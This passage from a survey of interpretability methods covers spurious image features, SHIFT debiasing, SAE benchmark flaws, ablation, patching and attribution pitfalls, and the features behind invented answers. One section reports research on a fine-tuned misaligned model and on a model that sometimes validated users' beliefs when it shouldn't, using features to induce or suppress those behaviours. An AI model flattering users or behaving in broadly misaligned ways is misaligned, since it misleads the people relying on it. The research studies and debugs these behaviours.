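The largest audits of relevance come from computer vision. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) studied when image classifiers rely on things that tend to appear with an object but aren't part of it, such as fingers next to a sticking plaster. They used neurons from the second-to-last layer of a network trained to resist small changes to its input, because such neurons tend to be easier to interpret. For each of 232 classes, they chose the five neurons that contributed most to the prediction, giving 1,160 class-neuron pairs.

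Five crowd workers judged each pair. They saw the five images that activated the neuron most, heatmaps of the important regions, and versions of the images altered to activate the neuron more strongly. They said whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background, gave a reason and rated their confidence. Their majority vote classed 160 pairs as "spurious", meaning that the neuron responded to something other than the main object, and the other 1,000 as "core".

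Five images are a small basis for a label, so Singla and Feizi ran a second study on the spurious pairs. For each pair, they took the class's 65 images with the highest activations and showed workers the top five and bottom five of those. In 152 of 160 cases, most workers said the heatmaps focused on the same thing in both sets. This is encouraging, but the check doesn't cover weak activations, because 65 images are only the top 5% of a typical class.

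A follow-up, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), extended the labels to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found 630 spurious pairs. The check on further images succeeded for 96.5% of core pairs but only 86.8% of spurious ones. For the other 83 spurious pairs, the first five images did not represent the rest well. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports that 137 crowd workers judged the added classes for 10 cents a task and earned about $8 an hour, which works out to only about 45 seconds per task. The majority vote also hides disagreement, since a 3–2 split counts the same as a unanimous answer.

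Singla and Feizi then used the labels to test ordinary classifiers by adding noise to different regions of the images. A standard network recognised drakes (male ducks) with 95.4% accuracy. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, reduced this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, reduced it by at most 4.6. So the workers' labels identified a real weakness in the classifier, which used water to recognise drakes. The neuron that responded to water was not itself in error, because there was water in the picture.

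Singla and Feizi note that their method may miss cues that a heatmap can't show, such as a person's gender. A later audit of a language model dealt with gender.

### SHIFT: removing what a person judges irrelevant

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, introduced a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They tested it on a classifier that had to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could do equally well by learning gender instead of profession. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so gender no longer predicted profession.

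The method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on a language model's internal states, and estimate which SAE features affect its answers most. There were 67 for Pythia-70M and 46 for Gemma-2-2B.
2. Have a person look at each feature's strongest examples and the words it promotes, and decide whether it is relevant to the profession. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant. One example was a feature that promotes female-associated language in biographies of women.
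3. Ablate the irrelevant features by setting them to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still removed.

The table gives accuracy in percent on the balanced test data, for Pythia and then Gemma. "Gender" is how well the classifier's answers predict gender, so 50 is ideal. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups.

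| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 / 67.7 | 87.4 / 81.9 | 24.4 / 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 / 67.3 | 87.5 / 82.3 | 24.4 / 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 / 76.0 | 54.0 / 51.5 | 76.0 / 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 / 95.0 | 52.0 / 52.4 | 89.0 / 92.9 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 / 90.2 | 60.1 / 50.1 | 67.7 / 86.7 |
| Features most tied to gender removed | 88.5 / 80.8 | 54.3 / 53.7 | 62.9 / 56.7 |
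| Neurons most tied to gender removed | 75.5 / 65.1 | 73.2 / 84.3 | 41.5 / 5.6 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 / 95.0 | 49.4 / 50.6 | 91.9 / 93.1 |

The concept bottleneck is a rival method whose classifier sees only how closely a text matches a list of concepts. The methods in the two rows about features and neurons "most tied to gender" use the balanced data to choose what to remove, whereas SHIFT has to choose without that data. Marks and colleagues also tried to audit neurons by hand but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

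SHIFT with retraining did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any data that separated gender from profession. This is strong evidence that the audit improved the classifier, but weaker evidence that the auditor judged individual features correctly, because the auditor rejected almost all of them. Marks and colleagues conclude that SHIFT finds the best features to remove, or nearly so, because it does about as well as removing the features most tied to gender. But each method removed 43 of the 46 Gemma features, so at least 40 were removed by both. For Pythia, the overlap was at least 43 of 55. Similar results were therefore likely even if the auditor had little skill at telling the features apart.

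The random control doesn't settle this either, because it drew on the SAEs' features in general, most of which hardly affect the classifier. A more informative control for Pythia would remove 55 features chosen at random from the 67 in the circuit. The same kind of control wouldn't help much for Gemma, because any two choices of 43 features would be nearly the same. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that labels may vary between annotators and between tasks, so a second auditor would also be useful.

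### The benchmark based on SHIFT

Researchers later turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAEs called Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). It trains a classifier on two concepts that always occur together, removes the N features most associated with the unwanted one, and measures how much of the bias disappears. No person judges the features, so SCR doesn't test auditing. SCR is meant to show which SAEs separate concepts well, which would be useful to know before an audit.

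Spurious correlation removal (SCR) does not reliably give better sparse autoencoders (SAEs) higher scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested it on artificial data with 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with room for 4,096 features each, and built a perfect one by hand from the 4,096 most common true features. When N, the number of features removed, was at its standard value of 10, SCR scored the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The rank correlation between SCR and how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones was 0.65 at N = 10, but −0.31 at N = 50 and −0.64 at N = 500, so better SAEs tended to score worse at the higher settings. One possible reason is that a good SAE needs only one feature for the unwanted concept, and removing hundreds more destroys information that the classifier needs.

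On a real model, SCR scores at N = 500 fell as the SAEs trained. At N = 10, they fell for two of four SAEs. The correlation was 0.65 at the standard setting but ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 in other versions of the artificial data. These results justify Chanin's recommendation to avoid the benchmark. They also weaken claims that rest on it. For example, Jin and colleagues cite better SCR scores as evidence that their training method makes SAEs more useful for interventions. The results don't count against SHIFT itself, because Marks and colleagues measured accuracy on real biographies.

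### When the reference standard is wrong

A feature may be right when an auditor or database is wrong. Simon and Zou found examples in ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. They compared its SAE features with Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators record what the parts of each protein do. One feature fires on a single amino acid in a pattern called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins on which it fired strongly had a Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot. Judged by Swiss-Prot alone, the exception was a false positive. But a second database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif in that protein, so the Swiss-Prot entry was probably incomplete. They found a similar case with a feature for a region called peptidase S1.

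InterPro confirms that each protein contains the pattern, but not that the pattern lies where the feature fired. For the Nudix protein, the sequence around that position also closely resembles known Nudix boxes, which makes a coincidence unlikely. Simon and Zou say that false positives "often" indicate missing annotations, but two confirmed cases can't show how often. They also used a third feature to propose binding sites that no database lists, which they say still need validation. The feature can't serve as evidence for its own correctness, so those firings can't yet be counted as errors or discoveries.

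A reference standard can also be right but use the wrong unit. Another feature fires on two amino acids in a kind of region that is hundreds of amino acids long. It fired in all 45 such regions in the test set and nowhere else. When Simon and Zou counted amino acids, its sensitivity was 1.1%, because it did not fire on the rest of each region. When they counted regions, its sensitivity was 100%. The same problem can arise in text if annotators mark a whole sentence as about rivers and the feature fires only on the word "river".

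Before counting a mismatch as an error, an investigator should check the reference standard against a source independent of both the feature and the original annotation. For text, this could be a new auditor who has the full document and doesn't know what the first auditors decided. If the new source supports the feature, the mismatch should not be counted as an error. If it supports the original annotation, the activation remains a candidate for a model error. If no such source exists, the case remains unresolved.

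The investigator should apply the same check to a random sample of the matches. Suppose a database supports 80 of a feature's 100 firings, and checking the other 20 reveals 8 missing annotations. The feature's precision seems to rise from 80% to 88%. But if the database is also wrong about 4 of the 80 matches, the true precision is 84%. Checking only the mismatches can never lower the measured precision, so it can make a feature look better than it is.

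## Testing whether the activation changes the output

Suppose the "rivers" feature fires on "bank" in "To borrow money, she went to the bank", and all the checks so far indicate that this activation is wrong by the written standard. The activation is a misrepresentation only if the model also uses it. To find out, an investigator has to change it while the model runs and see whether the output changes.

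### Five ways to change an activation

If a feature has activation f and decoder direction d, replacing f with another value v means editing the hidden state:

$$h' = h + (v - f)\,d$$

The rest of the state stays the same, including the part that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. The usual methods differ in where v comes from.

| Method | New value v | What a change in the output indicates |
|---|---|---|
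| Zero ablation | 0 | The output depends on the feature being active at all |
| Mean ablation | The feature's average over some set of texts | The output depends on how far the feature is from that average |
| Resampled ablation | Its value on a randomly chosen text | The output depends on this text's value and not just a typical one |
| Patching | Its value on a text chosen for comparison | The feature carries some of the difference between the two texts |
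| Steering | f plus a chosen amount | The direction can influence the output, whether or not it normally does |

The choice of the replacement value v can determine whether the test lowers or raises the disputed activation. Suppose the "rivers" feature has an activation of 5 on "bank" in the sentence about borrowing money. Zero ablation lowers this activation by 5. Mean ablation over ordinary text, where the feature's average is 0.1, lowers it by 4.9. Replacing it with the feature's activation on the last word of "To borrow money, she went to the lender", which is 1, lowers it by 4. But the feature's average is 6 over sentences containing the word "bank", because many of them are about rivers, so mean ablation over those sentences raises the activation by 1 and makes the supposed mistake worse.

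Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these methods on one scale. They worked with single neurons in models that judge statements true or false, but the arithmetic also works for a feature. If f′ is the activation on a comparison text and m is the midpoint between f and f′, the dose is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{f' - f}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between the two texts' values, and −1 sets it to the comparison text's value. With the lender sentence for comparison, f is 5, f′ is 1 and m is 3. Zero ablation is a dose of −1.5, which takes the activation below the comparison text's value, while mean ablation over the "bank" sentences is a dose of +1.5, which raises it to 6. Two investigators could both report that they had "ablated the feature" when one had lowered the activation and the other had raised it.

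The claim being tested should determine v. Here the claim is that the activation is too high for a sentence about money, so a suitable v is the feature's average activation over similar sentences that clearly don't involve a river.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

An SAE can have millions of features, and ablating them one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each. Attribution estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each part of the state changes:

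$$\text{attribution} = (f - v)\,\big(d \cdot \nabla_h \log p\big)$$

Here p is the probability of the answer in question. With v = 0, the attribution is the feature's activation times the gradient of log p along the feature's direction. An attribution of 0.5 means ablation should lower log p by about 0.5.

The estimate assumes that the gradient is constant from f to v. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) warn in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that the estimate is poor on the plateau of an S-shaped curve. For example, suppose a later layer turns the feature's activation into u = 1/(1 + e^(4−f)), and log p = 2u − 2.5.

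| | f = 4 | f = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of log p | 0.50 | 0.035 |
| Attribution | 2.00 | 0.28 |
| Real fall in log p after zero ablation | 0.96 | 1.93 |

At f = 8, u is almost at its maximum, so a slight change in the activation barely changes u and the attribution is small. Yet ablation cuts the answer's probability from 59% to 9%. At f = 4, the curve is at its steepest and the attribution is twice the real effect. Averaging the gradient over several points between v and f, a method called integrated gradients, mostly fixes both errors. With f = 8, the average gradient at activations of 1, 3, 5 and 7 gives an estimate of 1.93.

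Attribution is therefore useful for finding activations that may affect the output, but a low attribution doesn't prove that an activation has no effect. The investigator still has to ablate the disputed feature.

### Why recorded activations don't settle the question

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that records of which features tend to be active when a model gives a certain answer don't, in general, determine what an intervention will do. Such records are easier to collect than intervention results, but they can't generally replace them.

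Records of a model's activations and outputs may not show whether an activation changes the output. Suppose two models each have a state made of two numbers, which are equal on every natural text. One model outputs the first number and the other outputs the second. Their records are identical, so no correlation, comparison of averages or probe can tell the models apart. But raising only the first number by 1 raises the first model's output by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged. Guo and colleagues' theorem generalises this. If an intervention moves the state in a direction in which the observed states never vary, the records are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign, unless something else is known about how the model responds. The gradient supplies the missing information because it is computed from the model itself.

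The theorem's condition is easy to meet in their experiments because they compared at most eleven prompts at a time. Eleven prompts can differ in at most ten directions, while the states have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. So the theorem shows that observational evidence can mislead, but finding out how often it does requires experiments.

The experiments used GPT-2, two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as naming capitals, completing patterns and doing arithmetic. Each one ablated a single feature and compared the real change in the answer's log-probability with two predictions, one from the gradient and one from a linear probe fitted to the feature's score at the prompt's last position. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient gave the correct sign in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe did so in 17–35%.

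The probe's result looks worse than guessing because the probe predicted no change whenever a feature was inactive at the last position, and Guo and colleagues counted that as a miss. Their breakdown by feature and task allows a fairer comparison. Both methods predicted a non-negligible effect in 331 cases and agreed on its sign in 217 of them (66%). Probes are better than the headline figure suggests but still far less reliable than gradients. The gradients predicted signs better than sizes. Their predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but only at about 0.6 in the Gemma models.

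Guo and colleagues split the gap between the two predictions exactly into three parts:

- The model may respond to a small change in one prompt differently from how its output varies across prompts.
- Other parts of the state may vary along with the feature across prompts, although the intervention leaves them alone. The intervention may also change positions that the probe doesn't read.
- Ablation makes its largest edits where the feature is most active, and the model may be more or less sensitive there.

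In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method had ranked 39 features by how strongly their activations were associated with the answers. Ablating the top feature raised the probability only to 35.3%. Ablating the 23rd feature raised it to 40.3%, although that edit was a quarter of the size. The 23rd feature had therefore been lowering the probability of the correct answer. The gradient closely predicted both results. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards, using a rule that required attribution to have picked the more influential set of features, so it illustrates the problem but can't show how common it is.

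### Features chosen by attribution and by activation

Dupre la Tour and Mossing at OpenAI compared the two ways of choosing features on a misaligned model. Fine-tuning it to give inaccurate health information had made it behave badly in other ways too. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt, and selected the 100 features whose attribution differed most between the misaligned and acceptable answers. They also selected the 100 features whose activations differed most between this model and a well-behaved one.

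They then steered with each feature to suppress the bad behaviour in the misaligned model and to induce it in a well-behaved one. GPT-5 graded the answers. More of the features chosen by attribution worked in each direction, and their average effect was larger. The same was true in a second experiment, on a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing also explain why they multiply the gradient by the activation instead of using the gradient alone. A feature with a large gradient could produce the answer if it were active, but if it was inactive, it can't have caused the error, even if it would be effective for steering.

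One feature had the highest attribution in both experiments and induced both behaviours most strongly. It fires most strongly on heated political writing, and steering with it produces aggressive, incendiary text, so the researchers called it "provocative". An investigator who had run only one of the experiments could easily have labelled it "misalignment" or "flattery". The fact that a feature can induce a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that it represents that behaviour.

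### The same feature on another prompt

A feature's effect on one set of prompts may not carry over to the disputed prompt. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ablated features of Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 contexts each and compared the resulting changes in the logits, the model's scores for possible next tokens. Among features active throughout tasks such as copying a word or applying a made-up rule, only three of 239 selections across four tasks and three SAEs had effects that pointed in a consistent direction across contexts. Among features selected for their role in recalling which country a city is in, 25 of the 10,632 with enough data had consistent effects.

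Ablating nine of these features together cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating random features of similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. But the effect of a feature that helps to copy a word varies across the logits, because it has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

Hoang and colleagues compared effects over the whole vocabulary, which is a stricter test than most error claims need. The "rivers" feature might always make "fish" more likely relative to "loan" even if its effects on thousands of other words varied. The investigator should therefore state in advance which contrast matters and measure it on the disputed sentence and on others.

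Rewording can weaken a feature's effect without stopping it from firing. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". He trained a small SAE on such sentences and found features that each fired for one name. Ablating a name's feature lowered the correct name's lead by 0.89 logits on average. When he changed the sentence structure, the features still fired strongly, but ablation lowered the lead by only 0.42.

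### When later layers compensate

An ablation can also have little effect because later layers offset it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer can cause another layer to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found this in several model families and sizes. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, and it sometimes more than offset the ablation's effect.

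Ahmad and colleagues argue that some later components already counteract the signal in the unablated model and stop when the signal disappears, so no separate repair mechanism switches on. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the lead of the answer "true", and a later neuron responds by subtracting 2. Ablating the first neuron removes both effects, so the lead falls by only 3. The later neuron follows the same rule before and after the ablation, although its change in output looks like a repair.

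They tested this in four models by setting one or two influential neurons to different doses and measuring the contributions of later components. If the contribution of a component is E, their rule is

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the influential neurons, and a negative γ means that the component pushes against them. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of the slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two doses in between fairly well, explaining 65–91% of the variance. A backup that switched on only after damage should have given a bend instead.

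This is good evidence against an emergency response in these components. It doesn't show that all compensation works this way, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, and tested them mainly on one task.

The size of an ablation's effect also depends on the layer. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested features that respond to a single word, across 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. In 178 of them, ablating these features lowered the model's logit for that word significantly more than ablating random features of similar strength did. The effect was usually small. For features of ordinary nouns, the logit fell by 0.063 on average, and only 13% of ablations changed it by more than 0.1. In two Gemma-2-2B SAEs, ablations in late layers changed the final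 logit 13 to 30 times as much as those in early layers, but early ablations disrupted the following layers more.

Cho and colleagues also found that a word's place in the model's ranking stayed within a factor of two of its old place for 96–98% of features from a set of SAEs called LlamaScope, but for only 62–71% of Gemma Scope features in the Gemma-2 models. They attribute the difference to how the SAEs were trained. But they used LlamaScope only on Llama-based models and the other SAEs on other models, so differences between the language models could explain the gap.

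Ablation can test whether an activation changed an answer even when later components compensate for its removal. If the answer stays the same without the activation, the activation made no difference to that answer, though a later layer may still have used the feature. To measure the feature's direct contribution, an investigator can repeat the ablation while holding later components at their original values.

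### Patching that opens a dormant pathway

Patching can also produce an effect that the model would never produce by itself. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) demonstrates this with a network of three hidden units. In one version of it, the units for an input x are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The output therefore equals x, and all the information reaches it through h₃. The table shows the results of running the network on x = 1 with values patched in from a run on x = 5.

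| Patched part | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The whole state | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |
| h₃ alone | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| h₁ alone | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₂ alone | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The last patch works as well as patching h₃, which wrongly suggests that the network carries x to the output along this direction. In fact, h₁ has no connection to the output, and h₂ is always zero on natural inputs. The two runs differ along the direction only because of h₁, but the patch spreads this difference over both units, which switches on h₂ and changes the output.

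Makelov and colleagues suggest two checks. One is to drop the part of the direction that can't affect the output and patch again. Here that leaves h₂, and patching h₂ alone doesn't change the output. The other is to measure how much each part varies on natural inputs, which would show that h₂ never varies. They argued that a similar illusion had occurred in published work on real models. Wu and colleagues disputed this in a 2024 reply, arguing that the definition of an illusion would also cover intuitive and desirable explanations. A failed check is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't by itself prove that the patch was misleading.

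*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains when patching part of a state can have a larger effect than patching all of it. It proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts' combined effect has the opposite sign. In the small network, the halfway direction and h₃ each change the output by +4, and the one remaining perpendicular direction changes it by −4, for a total of 4. The most effective single direction would change the output by 8.3, more than twice as much as the whole state.

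Methods that learn a direction by rewarding larger effects tend to find directions that score higher than patching the whole state. In one published study, a learned sentiment direction scored 109.8% on a scale where patching the whole state scores 100%. On the CausalGym benchmark, the best-known method of this kind typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole state. A larger effect is therefore not stronger evidence that a direction carries the concept, as Tanyel and Ayvaz point out.

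Ordinary SAE training doesn't reward features for large effects, but searching thousands of features for the one with the largest effect introduces a similar bias. Patching the whole state at the same place is a useful reference but isn't sufficient, because in the small network, patching the misleading direction had exactly the same effect as patching the whole state.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many kinds of intervention often produce states outside the model's natural range. This can be harmless, but it can also activate circuits that stay inactive on natural inputs. Steering is especially risky because the investigator can add any amount of a feature. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, gradients predicted the effects of steering well when the steering strength was about the feature's maximum natural activation.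 At five times that strength, the predictions were off by more than half for most features selected by the statistical ranking. An effect that appears only at such strengths is weak evidence of what the feature does at an activation of 5.

### Features that act only together

Ablating one feature at a time can miss a joint cause. Suppose two features both represent rivers, and either one is enough to make the model continue with "fish". Ablating just one leaves the other active, so each appears to have no effect, and the continuation changes only when both are ablated. If the model instead needs both features, ablating either one removes the whole effect, so adding the two measured effects counts it twice.

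In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how often the effects of individual features fail to add up. For each prompt, they removed hundreds of different combinations of the 16 most active features and tried to predict the model's response. Adding up the individual effects ranked the combinations almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Allowing for interactions between pairs of features raised it to 0.996 and helped in all 18 combinations of model and task. When they steered with 16 features at once, individual effects gave a correlation of only 0.587, and including pairs raised it to 0.779. Adding up individual effects is therefore usually reasonable when removing features but much riskier when steering with them.

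Gradient estimates can be wrong about the effect of ablating several features together. Guo and colleagues ablated two sets of ten features on the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is". The summed gradient estimates predicted that both ablations would raise the probability of "Italian", but both lowered it. The single features they checked on that prompt had behaved almost as predicted.

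A joint ablation also has to combine features that are relevant to the same prompt. Munigety ablated fifteen name features together and found that GPT-2 still chose the right name 98% of the time, which he takes as evidence that the model has redundant pathways. But each feature was selected for one name, so on any given prompt most of the fifteen had little to do with the answer. The result shows that GPT-2 can usually choose the right name without these features, but it is weaker evidence that several of them can substitute for one another.

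The investigator should ablate the "rivers" feature alone, then together with other features that fire on "bank" and have similar labels or directions. If only the joint ablation changes the continuation, the investigator should attribute any error to the group.

### The controls

Suppose ablating the "rivers" feature changes the model's continuation from catching fish to taking out a loan. This change could have several explanations other than a mistaken idea of a river, and each needs a separate control.

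- **Random features.** Any sufficiently large disturbance can change an uncertain answer. The investigator should ablate random features that fire on the same word with similar strength, and check that the edits to the state are about equally large. Hoang and colleagues used 20 random sets for each comparison, matched for number of features, frequency and average strength. If the disputed feature has a larger effect than all 20 controls, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 21, or about 5%. That calculation assumes that the feature was fixed in advance. If it was the best of 100 candidates, each control should also be the best of 100 random features.
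- **Features with unrelated labels.** A feature for, say, past-tense verbs may have just as high an attribution as the "rivers" feature. If ablating it repairs the sentence equally well, the repair doesn't support an explanation in terms of rivers.
- **Answers that were already right.** Suppose a model answers 500 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. An ablation that flips 20% of its answers at random would repair 20 errors and break 80 correct answers. Someone who tested only the errors would report a 20% repair rate, although accuracy had fallen from 80% to 68%.
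- **Held-out prompts.** The investigator should choose the feature, layer and replacement value on one set of prompts and report results on another. The second set should include rewordings, since Munigety's features lost about half their effect when the sentence structure changed.
- **Inducing the error.** If an activation of 5 caused the mistake, setting the feature to 5 in similar sentences that the model handles correctly should make the same mistake more likely. The value should stay within the feature's natural range, and random features should get the same treatment. Failure to induce the error doesn't refute the claim, because the mistake may also need something else in the original sentence.

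### What a successful repair shows

If the repair passes these controls, the investigator can say that the feature's activation, compared with the chosen replacement, helped cause the wrong answer on prompts of this kind. That can be enough for someone who only wants to fix the behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the activation was false.

In the earlier example of "The key to the cabinets", a feature that correctly tracks the nearest noun could still lead the model to output "are". Lowering the feature's activation would correct the output to "is", even though the feature had tracked the noun correctly. For the same reason, correcting a comparison of 9.8 and 9.11 by ablating neurons associated with Bible verses wouldn't show that the model had represented the numbers as verses.

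If ablating a feature corrects the output, that doesn't show the error began at that feature. If an earlier layer represented "bank" incorrectly, the "rivers" feature may only be passing the mistake on, and ablating it would still help. The correction also doesn't show that the feature was the only cause, since removing any one of several necessary contributions can change the answer.

The state's content is a more plausible explanation for the change in output if the label predicts the details of that change. Lowering the "rivers" feature should make the model more likely to mention loans and less likely to mention fishing, without affecting its choice of "she" or "he". Raising it in the lender sentence should do the reverse. In sentences that really are about rivers, lowering it should make the continuation worse. An ablation that only makes the model more cautious, or more inclined to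 say "yes", would be unlikely to produce all of these results.

A failed repair is also ambiguous. The activation may be inert, another feature may carry the same content, or the SAE may have captured only part of what the model represents. Patching in the whole state from the lender sentence at the same layer and position helps separate these possibilities. If that changes the continuation and ablating the feature doesn't, something in that state affects the continuation, but the investigator hasn't shown that it is this feature. If neither has an effect, the cause probably lies at another position or layer.

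## Tracing a wrong answer back to a feature

Even a well-controlled repair is only part of the case for blaming a wrong answer on a feature. The full claim has four links:

1. The feature fired on this input, and the firing reflects the model's own state and not a fault of the SAE.
2. The feature stood for something that was false of this input.
3. The wrong answer depended on the activation.
4. Correcting the activation corrects other wrong answers of the same kind without breaking correct ones.

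Each of the four links assumes the ones before it. An investigator who is 80% confident of each link, given the earlier ones, should be 41% confident of the whole claim, because 0.8⁴ is about 0.41. In the published cases below, the weakest link is usually the claim that the feature stood for something false.

### Made-up answers and "known entity" features

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, sometimes invents facts. They used a transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce what a model's neurons compute, not just the resulting state. For each prompt they drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the active features raise or lower one another and the answer. The graph describes the transcoder's imitation of the model,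 so it can only suggest how the model itself works. In a joint review with other laboratories, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath likewise treat such graphs as hypotheses to test by experiment.

When someone asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologises and declines to answer, because it has no record of him. The graphs suggest this mechanism:

- Any conversation between a user and the assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, so declining is the default.
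- An unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
- A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the other two groups, and the model answers.

Lindsey and colleagues then changed these features in the model itself.

| Question | Normal answer | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Activate "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
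| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Inhibit "known answer" features | Sometimes gives a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Activate "unknown name" features | Doesn't decline |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Activate "known answer" features | Invents an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | A famous paper he didn't write | Strongly inhibit "known answer" features | Eventually declines |

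Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher, better known than Batson, who co-wrote the study. Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features fired on the Karpathy question, though more weakly than on the Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model recognised Karpathy's name, and that this switched off the default refusal even though the model couldn't name one of his papers.

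The experiments support the claim that the invented answer depended on these features. But Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features' activations by much more than their natural values, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

It is less clear that the features represented anything false. If they track familiar names, they were correct, since the model knows Karpathy's name, and the fault lies in how later features use familiarity to decide whether to answer. If they represent "known answer" and the model couldn't recall any of his papers, they were wrong. One could test this by asking the model different questions about Karpathy. If the features fire equally on questions it gets right and wrong, they would be tracking the name. If they usually don't fire on questions it can't answer, their firing on the question about his papers would be an error. The published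 examples don't distinguish between these possibilities.

The evidence for the repair has a similar gap. The repair replaced an invented title with a refusal, which is an improvement, but the same kind of change also damaged the correct answer about Jordan. To show that the repair corrects this kind of error, an investigator would have to count refusals and correct answers over many questions.

### Other tests of the known-entity account

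Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found SAE features of this kind in Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They left out the entities in between. One feature fired on "12 Angry Men", a real film, and another on "20 Angry Men", which doesn't exist. By this standard, an entity can count as known even if the model gets some facts about it wrong. So it isn't an error for a "known entity" feature to fire on such an entity when the model can't answer the question.

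Steering with the "unknown entity" feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, far more than steering with random features did. But Ferrando and colleagues steered by adding a vector about twice as long as the model's internal state, which would account for 80% of the new state's squared length if the two were perpendicular. Their other test is more convincing because it added no vector. They changed the model's weights so that no layer could write along the feature's direction, and the model refused much less often.

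A feature can mark unknown names reliably without controlling whether the model answers. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about invented places such as Norlandia. One SAE feature fired on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but multiplying its activation by up to 50 didn't change any refusals. This result doesn't directly contradict Ferrando and colleagues, because Galeone and colleagues chose a feature from a later layer, and multiplying an activation has no effect where the activation is zero.

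Declining may not be the default in other models either. In Kazei (2026), *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Qwen3-1.7B answered 784 factual questions and got 402 wrong. It declined 147, all about events after its training data ended. It seldom declined just because it lacked the answer, and no single SAE feature marked the answers it invented. Kazei suggests that the invented answers come from the model's ordinary way of answering when a fact is missing.

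When Kazei pushed the model's state towards refusal, most wrong answers opened like refusals, but only about a third became refusals. As a control, Kazei forced the model to begin with the same opening words without changing its state, and it refused at the same rate. So the push may have done little more than select the opening words. Claude's refusals also tend to start with "I apologize", so running the same control in the Claude experiments would show how much of the effect comes from the first few words.

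These results come from much smaller models than Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they don't refute the account of that model. But they are good reasons not to assume that an invented answer in another model comes from a "known entity" feature.

### Graphs that predict wrong steps in reasoning

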